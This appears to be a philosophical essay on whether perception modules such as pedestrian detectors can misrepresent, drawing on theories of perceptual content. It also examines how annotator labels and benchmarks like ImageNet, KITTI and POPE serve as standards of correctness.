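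Travis treats looks as public features of objects, whereas his opponents usually use "looks" to mean what an experience is like for the person who has it. One might therefore accuse him of confusing the two. Raleigh thinks the difference doesn't matter here, because the same look is compatible with many different scenes whether it is a feature of the object or of the experience.

Siegel's argument that experiences have content starts from the claim that they present properties "as being instantiated", meaning as properties that something has. Raleigh compares seeing to receiving a gift. Someone can give you a square object without telling you that it is square. Similarly, an experience might present a thing's squareness without representing that the thing is square. The comparison shows that Siegel's first step needs an argument, though not that experience works this way.

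### Does vision science put the error back into experience?

Shahmoradi accepts that looks don't fix content and argues for content from the way vision works. Because the retinal image is ambiguous, the visual system relies on assumptions, one of which is that light comes from above. A patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. If bumps and hollows are equally common, and light comes from above nine times in ten, Bayes' rule gives

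P(bump | shading) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A visual system that follows this rule produces an experience of a bump. When the patch is a hollow, Shahmoradi says, the experience itself is wrong, because the assumption helped to form it. Knowing about the error doesn't remove it, as with the fish in the mirror. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a white triangle even after they learn that none is drawn.

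The calculation explains why people see a bump but not how they recognise what their experience represents, so Wilson's second question remains open. Shahmoradi also relies on work suggesting that evolution favours useful perception over accurate perception. In one set of simulations he cites, creatures with more accurate perceptions could die out when competing with creatures whose perceptions tracked what was useful to them. If vision works like that, its states might be closer to Springle's instructions than to reports.

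Finally, he argues that either the relation to the object fully determines what an experience is like, or the visual system represents the scene. Naive realists can reject this choice. Campbell includes the perceiver's point of view in the relation, and Genone adds the perceiver's attention and the condition of her senses, but naive realists still have to explain the triangle.

Travis's argument supports a more modest conclusion than the one he draws. Wilson thinks nobody has yet shown what perceptual content explains that judgement couldn't explain equally well. Raleigh concludes that nobody is forced to think of looking as representing. Neither claims to have refuted the view that perception represents.

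### Illusion without misrepresentation

Genone tries to explain illusions without giving experience any content. On his view, appearances are properties that objects have because of their own features and the conditions around them. A white wall under yellow light has a different appearance from a yellow wall under white light, even if a viewer can't tell them apart. She sees the white wall's appearance correctly and makes a mistake only if she judges that the wall is yellow.

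In his example, someone enters a greenhouse with special lamps and judges that the plants are purple. Once she understands the lighting, the plants look the same to her, but she judges that they are green. Only her judgement has changed, so the error was plausibly in her first judgement.

The Müller-Lyer lines are harder for Genone to explain. A viewer who has measured them judges correctly that they are equal, but they still look unequal. Genone replies that they look the way equal lines with those arrowheads look, and suggests that the depth cues are too familiar for the viewer to notice the difference. This reply removes the false judgement, but not quite the impression that something is wrong. Raleigh, who is sympathetic to such accounts, admits that error in the experience itself is more plausible for optical illusions like this one. Genone sets total hallucination aside, and accepts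 that drugs or lack of sleep can make people aware of features of their own experience.

Locatelli and Wilson report that Naomi Eilan defends the relational view on different grounds. Burge's account of perception applies equally to blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they can't see. Eilan argues that this leaves consciousness with no part in explaining how perception connects us to the world. She also asks what makes someone perceive a particular property, such as a shape, rather than another with the same structure. Her answer is acquaintance, a conscious knowledge of things that doesn't depend on knowing truths about them. A critic could object that nobody can analyse this relation, so appealing to it names the problem without solving it. If Eilan is right, adding constancies to a detector would never be enough to determine which property it perceives.

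### Where a module could take something to be so

An image of the shop mannequin fits "pedestrian", "mannequin" and "person-shaped object" equally well. The detector, however, must choose from a fixed list. It computes a score sₖ for each class k and returns the class with the highest score:

output = argmaxₖ sₖ

A perception module that scores "pedestrian" at 4.1, "cyclist" at 2.3 and "background" at 1.0 returns "pedestrian". If Travis's account is applied to this module, error enters when the module replaces several possible descriptions with one.

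Brewer describes a similar step in people. A piece of white chalk under red light resembles both red things in white light and white things in red light, so in what he calls the thin sense it looks both red and white. In the thick sense it looks only red, because the viewer registers only its similarity to red things. Locatelli and Wilson observe that one can describe this registering as a kind of representation. Brewer allows this as long as the representation depends on the viewer's more basic relation to the chalk.

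The pixel array is the part of the module that most resembles the senses as Travis describes them, which represent nothing. As in the example of the man in the road and the photograph on the van, nothing in the array favours one scene over another. The resemblance is incomplete because, for a naive realist, seeing puts the man himself in view, while the array is only an effect of the light he reflects.

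It is harder to say whether the internal activations represent anything. Early layers keep many differences between images, and later layers discard some of them. By the last layer, the network may respond to a man and a poster in the same way. But failing to distinguish two things is different from mistaking one for the other. Travis's argument concerns what a conscious perceiver can recognise, so it doesn't show that activations lack content. They could still have content on Neander's or Shea's account.

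That leaves the output label, which does commit the module to one description. Suppose another program compares each box with the radar and discards any box that has no matching return. The program accepts some boxes at face value and rejects others. Travis denied that experience can be accepted or rejected in this way. The box can be, though its content may be wholly derived.

Whether the device takes anything to be so depends on what that requires. Arvo can withhold judgement, pick the object up and change his mind based on what he knows about shops. A detector with fixed weights can't do any of this, and even its empty result serves as a report. The program that checks the radar comes closer because it uses further evidence, but it follows a rule without grasping what a pedestrian is. If that grasp is necessary, the engineer or passenger who relies on the box makes the false judgement.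 If a selection that guides action is enough, the car itself can make the mistake. Travis's argument doesn't settle which is right, because it relies on the assumption that judgements have content and doesn't explain how they get it.

### Robots without a model of the world

Some engineers have tried to do without the label. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could act well without building an internal model of their surroundings. His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors. Each echo acted as a push away from whatever had reflected it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance:

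push = 1 / d²

The robot Allen treated each object as pushing it away, with a strength of 4 at half a metre and 0.25 at 2 metres. It added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. Further layers made it wander and head for distant places. Allen had no list of objects, so it could avoid a person without classifying her as a person.

A robot built on this plan can fail in at least two ways. If it is drawn towards a doorway with a strength of 4 and repelled equally strongly by a chair half a metre ahead, the two cancel and it stops, even though every distance it measured was right. If a smooth panel stands at an angle, the sonar pulse may bounce away from the sensor, and the robot drives into the panel. An engineer can describe both failures by what the robot did, without saying that it represented the chair or the panel as anything.

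Brooks held that the numbers his robots passed between processes had no meaning. Shea's account suggests otherwise, since the numbers help the robot avoid things only because they correlate with distance. On that account, the missing echo from the panel could lead to a misrepresentation, while the stop in front of the chair involves none. The engineer needs a similar distinction to make repairs, because the panel problem needs a better sensor and the chair problem needs a better way of combining the pushes. She can draw it by comparing each number with the true distance, whether or not the number represents that distance.

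## Whether misrepresentation requires conscious experience

Calling a detector's box a misrepresentation, rather than just comparing it with the street, implies that the box has content, and some philosophers think that content comes only from conscious experience. On their view, a car that brakes for a poster of a person hasn't mistaken the poster for a person, and saying that it has is speaking loosely, like saying that a plant wants water.

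Nobody has proved that perception modules lack conscious experience. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a probability model that weighs the main theories of consciousness, and applied it to large language models. The estimated probability that a large language model can be conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how much weight they gave each theory and how they interpreted the evidence. They warn that this range shows how much the assumptions matter, not how likely consciousness is. A pedestrian detector is much simpler, and few people suspect that it has experiences. We can therefore assume that it has none and ask what this would mean for its errors.

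### From experience to content

A state's content is original when it doesn't come from another state or from anyone's interpretation. Printed words have only derived content, because their meaning comes from the people who write and read them. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) says that a good theory must explain, among other things, where original content comes from and how a mental state can be directed at something false.

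According to phenomenal intentionality theory, all original content comes from conscious experience ("intentionality" is the philosophers' word for aboutness). If the theory is right, a perception module without conscious experience has no original content, so it can misrepresent only in a derived sense, if at all.

1. Only phenomenal states have original content.
2. A perception module has no phenomenal states.
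3. So the module's outputs have derived content at most.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of the theory. On the strong version, only phenomenal states have content, a view Kriegel (2013) attributes to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. On the moderate version, other states can have content too, but it comes at least partly from phenomenal states. The weak version claims only that some content is phenomenal, so a detector could still have original content of another kind. Step 1 therefore requires at least the moderate version.

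The best-known argument for phenomenal content comes from Horgan and Tienson (2002). They compare a person who sees a picture hanging crooked on a wall with a brain in a vat that has always had exactly the same experiences, but receives all its stimulation from a computer. Only the person's experience is accurate, because there is no crooked picture in front of the brain. Each could also seem to itself to check the picture with a spirit level. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the experience by itself determines what would make it accurate. They think this refutes theories on which all content depends on causes, evolution or learning, since the brain need not share any of the person's interactions with pictures.

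If two people look at two different crooked pictures, their experiences also have different accuracy conditions in one sense, because each experience depends on its own picture. Horgan and Tienson accept this but regard the shared condition as more basic. What the experience is like determines what could count as the picture, and the surroundings then determine which object, if any, fits.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that experience is sufficient for content, whereas step 1 says it is necessary for original content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore credits the argument with establishing only the weak version. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that it establishes even the claim Horgan and Tienson make, because that claim requires phenomenal and intentional states to vary together in a way the argument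 doesn't show. Raleigh's point about looks raises another difficulty. Horgan and Tienson give the example of a hologram that looks just like a crooked picture. They count the experience of it as inaccurate, but if the two look the same, it isn't obvious why the experience should be about pictures rather than about anything with that look.

### Could anything else supply content?

Many defenders of step 1 argue that content can't come from anything but conscious experience because physical facts leave it indeterminate. For example, a pedestrian counter might add the totals from two cameras and store the result in eight bits, which can hold numbers only up to 255. When it adds 200 and 100, it drops 256 and returns 44. It may have added wrongly, or it may have correctly computed another function, which agrees with addition up to 255 and then starts again from 0. The circuit's behaviour fits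 both descriptions. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about what people mean by "plus", and defenders of phenomenal intentionality answer that a person's conscious experience of meaning plus settles it.

This answer requires thoughts to have a distinctive feel. Horgan and Tienson say that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached parts of rabbits. Robert Wilson, a critic, tested this on himself in 2003. When he had the thought that George Bush was president, he noticed sounds and images from television news, but when he had the same thought again after a short break, he noticed none. Also, if the physical facts leave content open and experience settles it, then the physical facts can't fix what someone's experience is like either, which physicalists will not accept. A teleosemanticist would look at the circuit's history as well, and would count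 44 as an error if engineers kept this design because its totals matched the number of people.

John Searle argued for step 1 by noting that people always represent a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane, for example, can think of the same man as Superman or as Clark Kent. Searle thought only consciousness could explain this difference, so an unconscious state has content only if it is disposed to produce a conscious one. Someone asleep still believes that monkeys like bananas because she would consciously think so if the subject came up. On this view, a detector has no original content because it has no such disposition. Martin Davies replied that Searle might be right about one kind of aboutness, but that cognitive science relies on another kind, which doesn't depend on consciousness. If Davies is right, a module could have this second kind.

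Others object to causal theories in general. Woodward claims that causal relations alone cannot give anything content. A related complaint is that tracking an object doesn't explain why the object matters to anyone, or how a person can reason about it. This complaint has some force against theories meant to explain human thought. But to misrepresent, a state needs only a content that the world doesn't satisfy, and Neander, Millikan and Shea derive such contents from functions without mentioning consciousness.

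Colour is a harder case for tracking theories, which imply that colour experiences represent reflectance, the way a surface reflects light. Colours look like simple qualities, so defenders of phenomenal intentionality conclude that tracking theories get the content wrong. But this objection depends on how colours look to someone, so a light meter with a second sensor might represent reflectance even if human colour experience represents something else.

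The tracking and phenomenal intentionality theories could also both be true, since consciousness might consist in tracking things in the right way. A module that tracked pedestrians in that way would then be conscious, and step 2 would be false.

### Perceiving without awareness

Step 1 would face a more direct challenge if people sometimes perceived things, accurately or inaccurately, without being conscious of them. Stanbury (2020), in *Do we have Unconscious Perception?*, notes that Burge holds that perception is often but not always conscious. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) uses accuracy conditions and constancies, rather than experience, to distinguish perception from the earliest stages of vision.

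Much of the evidence comes from patients with damage to the brain's visual areas, such as those with blindsight. Surgeons removed the right primary visual cortex of a man known as DB to treat a tumour, and afterwards he reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. Researchers showed him a striped circle there and pressed him to guess whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. He was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Other patients with blindsight reach for and grasp objects that they deny seeing.

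A woman known as DF lost much of her conscious sight of shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She did no better than chance when researchers asked her the angle of a letter slot, but she turned a letter to the right angle when they asked her to post it. Goodale and Milner, who studied her, attribute this to two pathways in the brain, one that guides her hand and was intact, and one that supports conscious vision and was damaged.

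Researchers can produce something similar in people with healthy brains. In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a coloured pattern that changes up to ten times a second, and the other sees a still picture. The pattern can keep the picture out of awareness for a few seconds to three minutes. Jiang and colleagues (2006) hid nude photographs this way. Participants insisted that they had seen only the pattern, and they did no better than chance when asked about the photographs. Yet the photographs affected their attention. Heterosexual men's attention, for example, moved towards hidden pictures of women and away from hidden pictures of men.

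There are two ways to deny that these cases are unconscious perception. One is to say that the people were conscious of the stimulus after all. The evidence that they weren't is mostly their own reports, and someone with a very faint experience may say "no" because she only says "yes" when she is sure. Stanbury finds this doubt reasonable for blindsight and for DF, but not for flash suppression, which the philosopher Ned Block calls his favourite case of unconscious seeing.

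The other option is to say that the people weren't perceiving. Burge requires perception to belong to the whole individual rather than just to a mechanism in the brain. He thinks blindsight meets this requirement because it guides what patients do. Stanbury argues that none of the three cases meets it, although he thinks future work could still show that people perceive unconsciously.

The same doubt applies to a detector, which is part of a car roughly as a visual area is part of a person. If guiding action is enough, a detector's box that makes the car brake belongs to the car as a whole. But Burge also says that perception always comes with short-term perceptual memory and anticipation. A detector that processes each image separately lacks these, although a tracker that predicts where a pedestrian will be in the next frame has something like them.

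In blindsight, errors are harder to attribute to the visual system than successes. When DB said "horizontal" and the stripes were vertical, his guess was false, but his visual system may not have misrepresented the stripes. It might have carried too little information about them, leaving him to guess. To show misrepresentation, a researcher would need evidence that the visual state was as definite as in the successful trials and differed only in being wrong.

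Even an undisputed case of unconscious perception would not settle the question about modules, because DB is a conscious person. A defender of the moderate version can say that his unconscious states get their content from connections with his conscious ones. David Bourget, for instance, argues that low-level systems of this kind don't seem to represent anything once we imagine them outside the organism, and a detector was never inside one. Bourget and others also suggest that unconscious states may be phenomenal states that the person isn't aware of. That would preserve step 1, but anyone who accepts experiences that nobody notices has less reason to be confident of step 2.

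### An inner film and the world outside

In *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), the philosopher David Papineau argues that what a conscious experience is like doesn't determine what would make it true. He compares experiences to marks on paper, which could have the same shapes but express a different proposition, or none. He also argues that having a conscious experience can't be identical to representing something, because experiences are concrete events with causes and effects, whereas representing something is a relation to an abstract condition, which has no effects.

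In his view, experiences do have truth conditions, but only because they correlate with states of the world, and the effects of experiences on behaviour help determine which correlations count. If he is right, a detector does not need experiences to misrepresent. It can be wrong about the street in the same sense as a person, as long as its internal states have suitable correlations and effects.

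Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, agrees with Papineau that experiences are not relations to anything outside the person. She replies that philosophers use "representation" for two things, having truth conditions and having something in mind, and that he has overlooked the second. Having something in mind involves the kind of content that a cartoonist puts in a thought bubble. On Papineau's account, experience is like an inner film in which apparent objects have apparent properties. Mendelovici says this film is already content in the thought-bubble sense, and that an experience is true when the world matches that content.

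She supports this with the example of a brain in a vat that worries it is one. Someone could tell it that its experiences correlate very reliably with states of the computer and are therefore mostly true. This wouldn't reassure it, because it wants to know whether there really is a beach, as there seems to be. So correlation isn't enough for truth. She argues that it isn't necessary either, since a newly formed Swampman has no history of correlations but could still care whether the world is as it seems to him.

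Her examples are persuasive about beings to whom things seem a certain way, but they don't transfer easily to a detector that has only run in a driving simulator. Its boxes correlate with simulated pedestrians, and it has no worries to answer. The engineers may worry that it will fail on a real street, but that worry is about how they plan to use it.

Mendelovici also admits a difficulty for her own side. Nothing in the inner film can specify how the world has to correspond to it, because any instruction in the film would be "just more movie". She suggests that experiences that refer directly to themselves might solve the problem, but leaves open whether they can. This difficulty makes step 1 a weaker objection to modules. Horgan and Tienson think that an experience determines its own accuracy condition. If Mendelovici's difficulty has no solution, they are wrong, and consciousness doesn't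 supply the accuracy condition that the detector is supposed to lack.

### Maps, thermometers and fuel gauges

Wherever the content of human mental states comes from, people can give content to things that have no experiences. A road map can be wrong because mapmakers and drivers share a convention about what its symbols mean. If the map shows a bridge where there has never been one, a driver who reads it correctly ends up with a false belief.

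A thermometer's liquid rises with the temperature whether or not anyone looks at it, but its height indicates a number of degrees only when there is a scale to read it against. The same height is 20 on a Celsius scale and 68 on a Fahrenheit one. If the printed Celsius scale slips and the column stands at 22 in a room at 20 degrees, the thermometer is wrong by 2 degrees, even though the liquid still responds normally to temperature.

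A fuel gauge usually relies on a float in the tank. On a steep slope the fuel collects at one end, and the needle may point to half when the tank is a quarter full. A driver who knows this won't be misled, but the gauge is still wrong by the manufacturer's standard. Derived content therefore doesn't have to follow each user's interpretation. Shea might say that the gauge also has original content, since its design gives it a function. A defender of phenomenal intentionality would trace all of its content back to the designers' conscious intentions, but could still agree with Shea that the reading is wrong.

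A detector's documentation can define what its outputs mean, as a key does for a map's symbols. If the engineers define class 14 as "a person on the road who is not in or on a vehicle", the 50 boxes around posters are false, and no one needs a theory of original content to say so. But redefining the class as "person-shaped object" would make the same boxes accurate without any change to the network, so the engineers have to settle the definition before they count the errors.

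Derived content is also enough for working out who made a mistake. Say the detector reports "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", and its documentation says that distances start at the camera, which is 2 metres behind the front bumper. The team responsible for the controller assumes that distances start at the bumper. At 11 metres per second, with braking at 5.5 metres per second squared, the car needs

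11² / (2 × 5.5) = 11 metres

to stop. The controller brakes as if it had 12 metres, but it has 10, and the car hits the pedestrian. The output was accurate, so the fault lies with whoever misread the documentation, or with whoever wrote it unclearly. Had the documentation said "from the bumper", the same output would have been false, and the perception team would have had to answer for it.

Documentation rarely covers what happens inside the network. Cappelen and Dever imagine that a bank refuses a woman named Lucie a mortgage because SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number indicates about her. The bank tells her it means nothing by itself. If all of a network's content is derived, the bank is right, at least until somebody finds a way to interpret the number. An engineer who wants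 to say that a hidden layer misrepresented a pedestrian must either interpret the layer herself or rely on a theory such as Neander's or Shea's.

Kriegel proposes a standard that doesn't depend on a written specification. A state without phenomenal character has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except the facts about derived content. Kriegel intends this to cover the unconscious states of minds, but one could extend it to a detector's outputs and hidden layers. The interpreter would have to choose between "pedestrian" and "person-shaped thing" based on what causes the state, how training shaped it and what uses it. Proponents of causal and functional theories already disagree about these facts, so it is hard to know which content the interpreter would ascribe.

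The detector has no point of view. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to a person, who can wonder whether they are, but nothing looks any way to the detector. When it draws a box around a poster, its output may be false, but nobody is under an illusion unless a passenger or an engineer believes the box is correct. Mendelovici takes a similar view of content itself, recognising derived representation but not regarding it as genuine intentionality.

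### What each theory implies

Naive realism doesn't settle whether modules can misrepresent. According to naive realism, conscious seeing isn't a matter of representing, but a detector without experiences doesn't see in that sense. A naive realist can consistently accept Millikan's account of the detector's output, or hold that the output has only derived content. Some philosophers combine naive realism with phenomenal intentionality, and they would base their view of the detector on phenomenal intentionality.

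The verdicts below are for a detector that has no phenomenal states but has an ordinary training history and controls a car's brakes.

| Theory | Can the detector misrepresent? | What sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | No, because anything that reliably causes the output satisfies its content | Whatever reliably causes the output |
| Neander | Yes | What the detector has the function of responding to |
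| Millikan | Yes | The condition on which the controller's success depends |
| Shea | Yes | The correlation that explains how the system succeeds |
| Burge | Probably not, because it has no evolved function; lack of experience is no obstacle | For perceivers, the accuracy conditions that vision science relies on |
| Papineau | Yes | The state of the world with which the detector's state correlates, given its effects on behaviour |
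| Phenomenal intentionality, strong version | Not literally | For the detector, only the meaning that people give the output |
| Phenomenal intentionality, moderate version | Yes, but only through derived content | The people who define and use the output, or Kriegel's ideal interpreter |
| Naive realism | No verdict | A separate theory has to supply one |

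## Human labels as the standard of correctness

To count a detector's errors, engineers need a definition of "pedestrian" and knowledge of what was in front of the camera. They can write the definition in the detector's documentation, but for most recorded images nobody checked the scene itself, so they use annotators' answers as the ground truth.

### From a street to a stored answer

Annotators choose from a fixed list of classes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which introduced a widely used collection of street images, defines each class on its list. For example, "sky" excludes tree branches and leaves. The Cityscapes guidelines, quoted in *CorrMem* (2026), also cover awkward cases. To label a human, annotators imagine that she moves one metre and stops again. If she would walk that metre, as someone pushing a bicycle would, they label her "person".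 *InfraParis* (2023) uses the same rule.

Other datasets define these classes differently. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a collection of laser scans, uses "bicyclist" for anyone riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one, which presumably includes someone pushing it. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) lists wheelchairs among the vehicles that riders use, so it counts a wheelchair user as a rider, whereas Czarnecki and Salay's definition seems to count them as a pedestrian. It also has a separate class for pictures of people, so a "pedestrian" box around a poster is an error. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the LLVIP dataset puts riders, passengers and people on foot into one class. A detector that labels similar scenes in the same way could therefore do well on one of these datasets and badly on another.

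One annotator can make mistakes, so careful projects collect several answers. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had three annotators in turn mark objects with a point, two draw or correct a box around each point, and at least eleven choose a class for each box. They kept a class as the label if it won more than half the votes. The votes were not fully independent, because annotators saw a suggested class. For kitchen objects in one dataset, the suggestion raised that class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced this effect to about 7 points.

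A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) got better results from an older method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each annotator's error rate from all the answers and gives reliable annotators more weight. Suppose two classes are equally likely beforehand. An annotator who is right 95 per cent of the time says "pedestrian", and two who are right 60 per cent of the time say "cyclist". If they make mistakes independently, the odds in favour of "pedestrian" are

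(0.95 / 0.05) / (0.60 / 0.40)² = 19 / 2.25 ≈ 8.4

so the one reliable annotator outvotes the other two. The calculation assumes that one of the answers is true and the other is a mistake.

### Scoring outputs against labels

Benchmark accuracy is easy to count when a module returns one class per image. But a detector's boxes almost never match the labelled boxes exactly, so engineers measure how much they overlap:

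intersection over union = area of overlap / area covered by either box

Suppose the labelled box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 40 × 100 = 4,000 pixels, and the two boxes together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the ratio is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

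Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) point out in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that a higher value isn't always safer. If the same labelled box fits the pedestrian tightly, a predicted box of 45 by 100 pixels inside it scores 0.9 but leaves a strip of the pedestrian outside. A box of 80 by 120 pixels around it scores only 5,000 / 9,600 ≈ 0.52 but covers her completely. A car that avoids the predicted box with no extra margin could clip her in the first case but not in the second.

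Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the labelled one, and they propose enlarging every predicted box until this holds for all the training images. They then tried to prove that the enlarged boxes would also cover pedestrians on the road. The proof failed, even though they assumed the detector behaves on the road exactly as it does on the training images. It was missing a simple rule of geometry and the premise that each labelled box actually surrounds the pedestrian.

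### Six votes against four

Suppose ten annotators label an image of a woman pushing a bicycle, and six say "pedestrian" while four say "cyclist". The majority label is "pedestrian", so a module that answers "cyclist" is marked wrong, just as it would be for answering "litter bin". On 100 images with the same split, a module that always answers "cyclist" has an accuracy of 0 per cent, although four in ten annotators agree with it every time. The annotators themselves would average only 60 per cent. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the vote shares and scoring the module's probabilities against them.

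The majority label also depends on which annotators are asked. If 60 per cent of all possible annotators would say "pedestrian", a new group of ten would produce a majority for "cyclist" about 17 per cent of the time and a tie about 20 per cent of the time. The module's score could therefore change even if the woman and the module stayed the same.

All ten annotators can see that she is on foot and has a bicycle, but they disagree about which word applies. The four are mistaken under the Cityscapes instruction, and the six are probably mistaken under the *SemanticKITTI* definition. If the project gave no instruction, there may be no correct label, and Dawid and Skene's method would be wrong to treat the four as less reliable.

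Asking annotators a better question may improve labels more than collecting extra votes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) split "Is the object a pedestrian?" into two questions, one about whether it is a real human and one about what the person is doing. They multiplied the share of annotators who said it was a real human by the share who chose walking, running or standing. If all ten annotators say a figure is a real human and nine choose one of those three activities, the result is 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9. The first question excludes posters and mannequins, but counting only those three activities also excludes someone sitting on the kerb, whom a car must still avoid hitting.

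The woman killed by a self-driving test car in Tempe in 2018 was pushing a bicycle. A driving system that models her motion as a cyclist's will predict her path badly, so "pedestrian" is probably the better label for driving. It is better because of how she moves, and would be just as good even if six out of ten annotators labelled her a cyclist.

### What re-labelling ImageNet found

A label can fail as a standard because an annotator made a mistake, because the image supports several labels, or because the class list omits what the image shows. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) measured all three problems in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which researchers commonly use as a test set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and one label per image, usually taken from the search query that found the photograph.

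Earlier projects had questioned these labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected five human ratings for each proposed label. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), Northcutt and co-authors (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels and then asked five crowd workers to check them. Volkov and colleagues relabeled the images from scratch. Seven trained annotators, who could see suggestions from other networks, studied related classes together, revised the definitions where necessary, and drew boxes around the objects that a viewer notices at once.

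| Problem | Images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong, but another class on the list is right | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| Several classes on the list apply | 16,666 | 33.3% |
| No class on the list applies | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a snake that most people can hardly tell from the viper. The project identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and more votes from non-experts would hardly have helped.

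The 33.3 per cent share of images with several labels depends on how hard the annotators looked. They began by labelling every visible object, but stopped doing so when they found objects that people could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the context. In earlier re-labellings, the share was between 11.0 and 21.6 per cent.

Volkov and colleagues rescored models using the new labels, counting an output as correct if it matched any of the image's labels and leaving out images without a listed class. The score of GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91 per cent. On the 2,763 images with a single correct class and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 scored 46 per cent and EVA-02 scored 36. We would expect this if EVA-02 had partly learned to predict ImageNet's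 labels, including the mistakes. However, annotators saw suggestions from models similar to GPT-5.4 during a later check, which may have biased the new labels in its favour.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this re-labelling with the one from 2020. Excluding images with an unsure annotation, 11.1 per cent of the original labels are wrong according to the newer re-labelling, and 15.7 per cent according to the older one. The two agree on whether the label is right for 86 per cent of images, but these figures imply that the label is wrong according to both for only about 6 per cent.

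Wrong labels are especially common among the images that models fail on. Guo found 1,892 images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet all got wrong. Among those with a decided annotation, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Researchers often build harder benchmarks from images that models fail on. In one of these, ImageNet-Hard, 32 per cent of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. Some other datasets have fewer wrong labels. In ImageNet-A, for which people selected clear images after the models had failed on them, about 10 per cent of labels were wrong. A 2019 project called CIFAR-10H collected about 50 votes per image for CIFAR-10, and the most common vote differs from the label for only 0.8 per cent of images.

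### Objects that nobody labelled

In object detection, the most common label error is a missing box. If a detector finds a pedestrian the annotators missed, the benchmark counts the detection as a false alarm. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four well-known datasets. Experts then checked 500 or 600 images from each and counted the visible objects missing from the old and new labels.

| Collection | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
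|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI's figure is high partly because it includes objects in regions that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. Penquitt and colleagues compared the old and new labels directly and counted 22,710 missing objects. The count fell to 961 when they included only objects at least 40 pixels high with a vote share of at least 80 per cent. For pedestrians alone, the 2025 study found between 42 and 683 missing labels, depending on similar choices, compared with 896 existing labels.

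These omissions can change which detector looks best. The usual score, average precision, rewards a detector for finding labelled objects without drawing boxes that match no label. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on KITTI against both the original and the new labels. YOLOv8-L, which was fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7, probably because it had learned to leave out the objects that KITTI's annotators left out. Grounding DINO, which accepts class names as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which is roughly true for COCO and Pascal VOC but not for KITTI.

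The new labels also miss objects. In COCO, 3,057 boxes appeared only in the original labels, and reviewers who re-examined them accepted 2,037 as real objects.

### When the output is a sentence

Vision-language models can describe an image in any words, but benchmarks usually compare their descriptions with a fixed list of classes. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure called CHAIR, which uses a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to COCO's 80 classes. An object is "hallucinated" if the caption mentions it but COCO's annotations don't include it. If a caption mentions a man, a dog and a bicycle, and the annotations list only a person and a bicycle, then one of the three mentioned objects, the dog, is hallucinated. CHAIR ignores any mention of a lamp post, whether or not the image contains one, because COCO has no such class.

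The POPE benchmark uses yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether there is a chair in the image. According to *ESC* (2026), its COCO version has 9,000 questions in three sets. One set draws its absent objects at random, another from the most frequent classes, and the third from classes that often occur alongside the objects in the image. A "yes" to an absent object counts as a hallucination. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds a similar test from Pascal VOC, with one present and three absent objects per image. A model that always answered "no" would be right 75 per cent of the time on this test, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model can recognise objects.

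By 2025, models gave few false "yes" answers on POPE. *DASH* (2025) re-examined those that remained, found that many involved faulty or ambiguous labels, and concluded that the benchmark was saturated. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-annotated the COCO images and found that the ranking of models shifted notably. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses these corrected labels. On the original labels, a low hallucination rate may partly reflect how well a model matches COCO's omissions.

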